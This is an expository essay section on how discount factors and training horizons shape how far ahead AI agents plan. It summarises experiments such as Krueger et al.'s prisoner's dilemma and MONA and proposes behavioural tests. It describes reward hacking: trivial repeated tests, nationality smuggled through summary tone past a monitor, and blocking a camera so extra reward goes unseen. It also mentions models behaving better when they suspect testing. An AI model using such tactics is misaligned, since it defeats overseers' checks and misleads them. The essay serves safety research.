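Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether agents trained at γ = 0 would still act for the sake of later rewards. Their test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

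| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it increases the discounted return only when γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0 the agent should always defect, although always cooperating would give it 0.5 more reward per step.

With plain REINFORCE, the agents almost always learned to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Every learner still used γ = 0, but agents in large populations often learned to cooperate. Replacing learners more often also made cooperation more common.

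One cause is that the outer loop can reward results over a longer period than the learner does. When Krueger and colleagues used a second REINFORCE learner as the outer loop, cooperation appeared only if that learner added up rewards over more than one step. Population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared agents after every step, so there had to be another cause. An agent that usually cooperates has probably just done so, which raises its current reward and makes it more likely to be copied.

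A similar correlation distorted Q-learning's value estimates, even without an outer loop. If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that tends to repeat its previous action mostly receives −0.5 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates. In three of five runs at γ = 0, the two value estimates stayed close together and the agent cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. In another set of five runs, reprinted in *Scheming AIs*, two agents cooperated almost as often.

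The policy in the REINFORCE experiments was a single number, the probability of defecting, so the agents could not plan or represent the future. The results show that setting γ to 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but they leave open how strong selection by outer loops is in large networks. Carlsmith expects outer loops to be much weaker than gradient descent in many cases.

Ordinary tuning is also an outer loop. A designer who trains agents with several discount factors and keeps the one with the highest win rate selects for distant results, whatever γ that agent was trained with.

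Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that the benefit of cooperating goes to another learner. This almost eliminated cooperation in most versions of the test, though with ten learners and replacement after every step it still occurred up to 20% of the time.

The remedy failed in a more realistic simulation, in which a program recommended news articles and its choices changed what users liked and whether they came back. Recommenders trained with population-based training became accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. Above 60% accuracy, they caused more change than equally accurate recommenders trained without it.

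### Short-horizon training as a safety measure

Some designers may want a short horizon because it removes the incentive to prepare harmful plans. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines a short horizon with an overseer who looks further ahead. It trains each action on its immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The rewards that actually follow do not affect how that action is trained, as at γ = 0. The agent can still carry out a long plan if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

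MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an agent earns reward in an unintended way through several steps that work only in combination. The researchers compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same feedback.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. It was also rewarded for valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model earned less training reward but did better on a hidden set of good tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told both models at the start to be bad programmers,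 so the size of the gap may be different in normal training.

In the second environment, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the summary alone. The rewarded decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The model received +1 for the rewarded decision and −1 for the other, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

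The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above that limit, and the one trained with MONA scored roughly at it. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary and received almost no penalties from a monitor that looked for references to nationality. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

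The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was used to test horizons between these extremes. An agent on a small grid earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can earn the reward for both boxes. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the best policy for horizons from one step to the full 50. Blocking the camera became more common as the horizon grew.

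They also added random errors to the overseer's approval. With less reliable approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but with at least one horizon it still did well without blocking the camera. When more boxes were needed to block the camera, longer horizons were safe. A designer who knew the length of the shortest harmful plan could use this to set the horizon, but that length is usually unknown.

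A neural network trained with PPO gave the same result at the two extremes. MONA could even retrain a policy that initially blocked the camera every time to stop doing so, which shows that it does more than keep the agent from discovering this behavior.

These results support the view that agents do not prepare for rewards beyond their training horizon. But the researchers tested the agents in their training environments, so the results provide little evidence about goals that might appear elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks but doesn't guarantee that agents will avoid them. A model might already have a longer-term goal from earlier training, or a first step that earns immediate reward might happen to set up a later hack. MONA also can't prevent a single-step hack, such as writing a program that recognizes each test and returns the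 expected answer.

An agent trained with MONA can't learn good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. In theory, perfect approval makes MONA's policy optimal, and approval based on an expert's true value function makes it at least as good as the expert, but real approval is less accurate. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because reward hacking still did limited harm and monitoring could catch much of it.

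Approval must also not depend on the action's actual consequences. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from the summary. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summary, and nationality affected the decisions again. If the overseer observed the whole real outcome, MONA would become ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studies the open problem of how much approval can depend on outcomes before the protection is lost. It also stresses that a short horizon alone is not enough, because a hack may be rewarded immediately.

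### Time preferences elicited from language models

Researchers can test how a language model weighs the future by asking it questions. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the amount that each model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that amount is $2,000, money at that delay has a weight of one half.

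GPT-4o's discount weights fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly. The hyperbolic fit also improved with model size, although the researchers left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve. The shape of the curve does not establish their conclusion that larger models place considerable weight on the future, since a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per month gives money five years away a weight of less than 2%.

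The training discount is unlikely to be the source of these preferences, because designers usually train language models at γ = 1, on episodes much shorter than a month. The models may instead be imitating people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a conversation in which a model attributes its answers to a discount rate commonly found in experiments on people. Models' explanations of their own answers are not very reliable, but this one is consistent with the human-like curve.

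In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between sooner and later money. The models' discount rate, k, was below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. If k is measured per day, as is usual for this questionnaire, money 100 days away keeps at least 67% of its value for the models and 43% for people. This preference was not stable, since asking for step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

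They also tested whether models respect a deadline. The prompt offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, and stated when the result would matter. With a deadline between one and five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum 47% to 53% of the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models chose consistently, at 95% to 100%. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

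Rios-Sialer and colleagues could also shift Qwen3-4B's preference by changing its activations while it ran. One change multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. The training discount was therefore not the only thing that could determine how far ahead the model seemed to look.

A model that discounts normally becomes more willing to wait for a larger payment as the extra amount grows, and less willing as the delay lengthens. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both and found that most of the models it tested, including several reasoning models, did not follow this pattern.

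Even consistent answers may not predict what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applied the general method of *Utility Engineering* to seven models. Rankings fitted to some of the models' choices predicted 94% of their other choices, but the paper reports a gap between these preferences and behaviour. Its questions were about religions, animals, countries and policies rather than time. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes a separate comparison in which Yamin and colleagues found only moderate consistency in the preferences that models revealed through their choices. Elicited time preferences are therefore weak evidence about how an agent would trade present reward for later consequences in a real task.

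### Moving a delayed cost across the horizon

A behavioural test avoids this problem by requiring the agent to give something up to pursue a later consequence. The decoders that predicted OpenAI Five's attacks, by contrast, showed only what information the agent held.

Suppose an agent can take a shortcut that earns 1 immediately but loses 10 after k steps, and the agent can see k before choosing. At γ = 0.99, taking the shortcut gives the higher discounted return when k is above 229. A tester would train the agent on delays well below and well above 229, hold out some delays for testing, and plot how often the agent takes the shortcut at each delay.

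If the agent starts taking the shortcut when the loss is about 229 steps away, it weighs later losses as the discounted objective does. If it takes the shortcut even when the loss comes much sooner, it has probably not learned to connect the two, and more training or a better value function should move the switch closer to 229 steps. If it still avoids the shortcut when the loss is 400 steps away, it gives up about 0.82 in discounted return each time. This suggests that it gives later losses more weight than the objective does, unless training has not yet had time to remove the habit.

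The end of an episode needs a slightly different test, with γ = 1 and every loss placed before the end during training. In the test, a countdown shows that the loss will come after the end. An agent that now takes the shortcut has learned that the end matters. An agent that refuses has extended its aversion to losses beyond the training horizon, though it may just avoid anything with a countdown. Replacing the loss with a harmless event would separate these explanations. Training could then continue on the new cases, and the number of updates needed to remove the refusal would show how persistent it is.

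For a language model that writes software, the shortcut could be a quick fix that passes the current tests but breaks a later task. The tester would place that task either before or after the session ends. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, so *Scheming AIs* recommends studying how concern for the future develops in models that do not yet understand their situation.

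### Changing the episode length

Suppose an investment reduces reward by 1 immediately and adds 3 after 50 steps, again with γ = 1. In a 200-step episode, it is worth making until step 150. A tester could train separate agents on episodes of 100, 200 and 400 steps, show them the time elapsed and the time left, and then run them all for 1,000 steps.

| When the agent trained on 200 steps stops investing | What it suggests |
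|---|---|
| About 50 steps before the new end | It takes the actual end into account |
| At about step 150 | It has learned a schedule from training |
| Never | It values the investment itself, or its goal has no time limit |

An unfamiliar clock reading could also disrupt the agent's behavior, so it is best to lengthen the test episodes gradually. If the agent also keeps investing in the last 50 steps of ordinary 200-step episodes, the cause may be incomplete training.

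Existing experiments show that the episode length used in training affects an agent's later behaviour. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained web-browsing agents with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps. The agent trained with 5 steps often stopped too early, even when it was allowed many more. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), doubling the training horizon made a command-line agent persist too long. On a simple text-editing task, its successes fell from 5 in 8 attempts to 3 in 8, and its average run grew from 13.0 rounds to 23.1. It often kept correcting minor faults in work that was already good enough. Both studies measured how long agents persist, which does not show whether they care about what happens after they stop.

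### Varying γ with everything else fixed

Repeating the shortcut test at different discounts can also show whether γ itself sets the agent's horizon. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 10, the objective's switching point is 114 steps at γ = 0.98, 229 at γ = 0.99 and 459 at γ = 0.995. The runs should use the same rewards, episode length, starting network, amount of data and λ, with several random seeds for each discount.

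If the agents' switching points move with the predicted ones, γ controls how heavily the agents weigh later losses, at least in this task. If the points move when γ is low but not when it is high, the agents are probably failing to connect distant losses with their causes. If the points hardly move at all, something else sets the horizon, such as habits from earlier training or a poorly trained value function.

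A run at γ = 0 is a useful control because the shortcut is then always the better choice under the objective. If an agent still avoids it, there must be another cause, such as a correlation like the one that led Q-learning astray. The tester should keep every run, including apparent failures, since discarding agents with bad long-run results would add the kind of outer loop that made Krueger and colleagues' agents cooperate. Their prisoner's dilemma is a version of the test that takes even less compute. Agents should start cooperating when γ rises above 0.5, and frequent cooperation below that value would show that the training process rewards longer-term behaviour than its discount implies.
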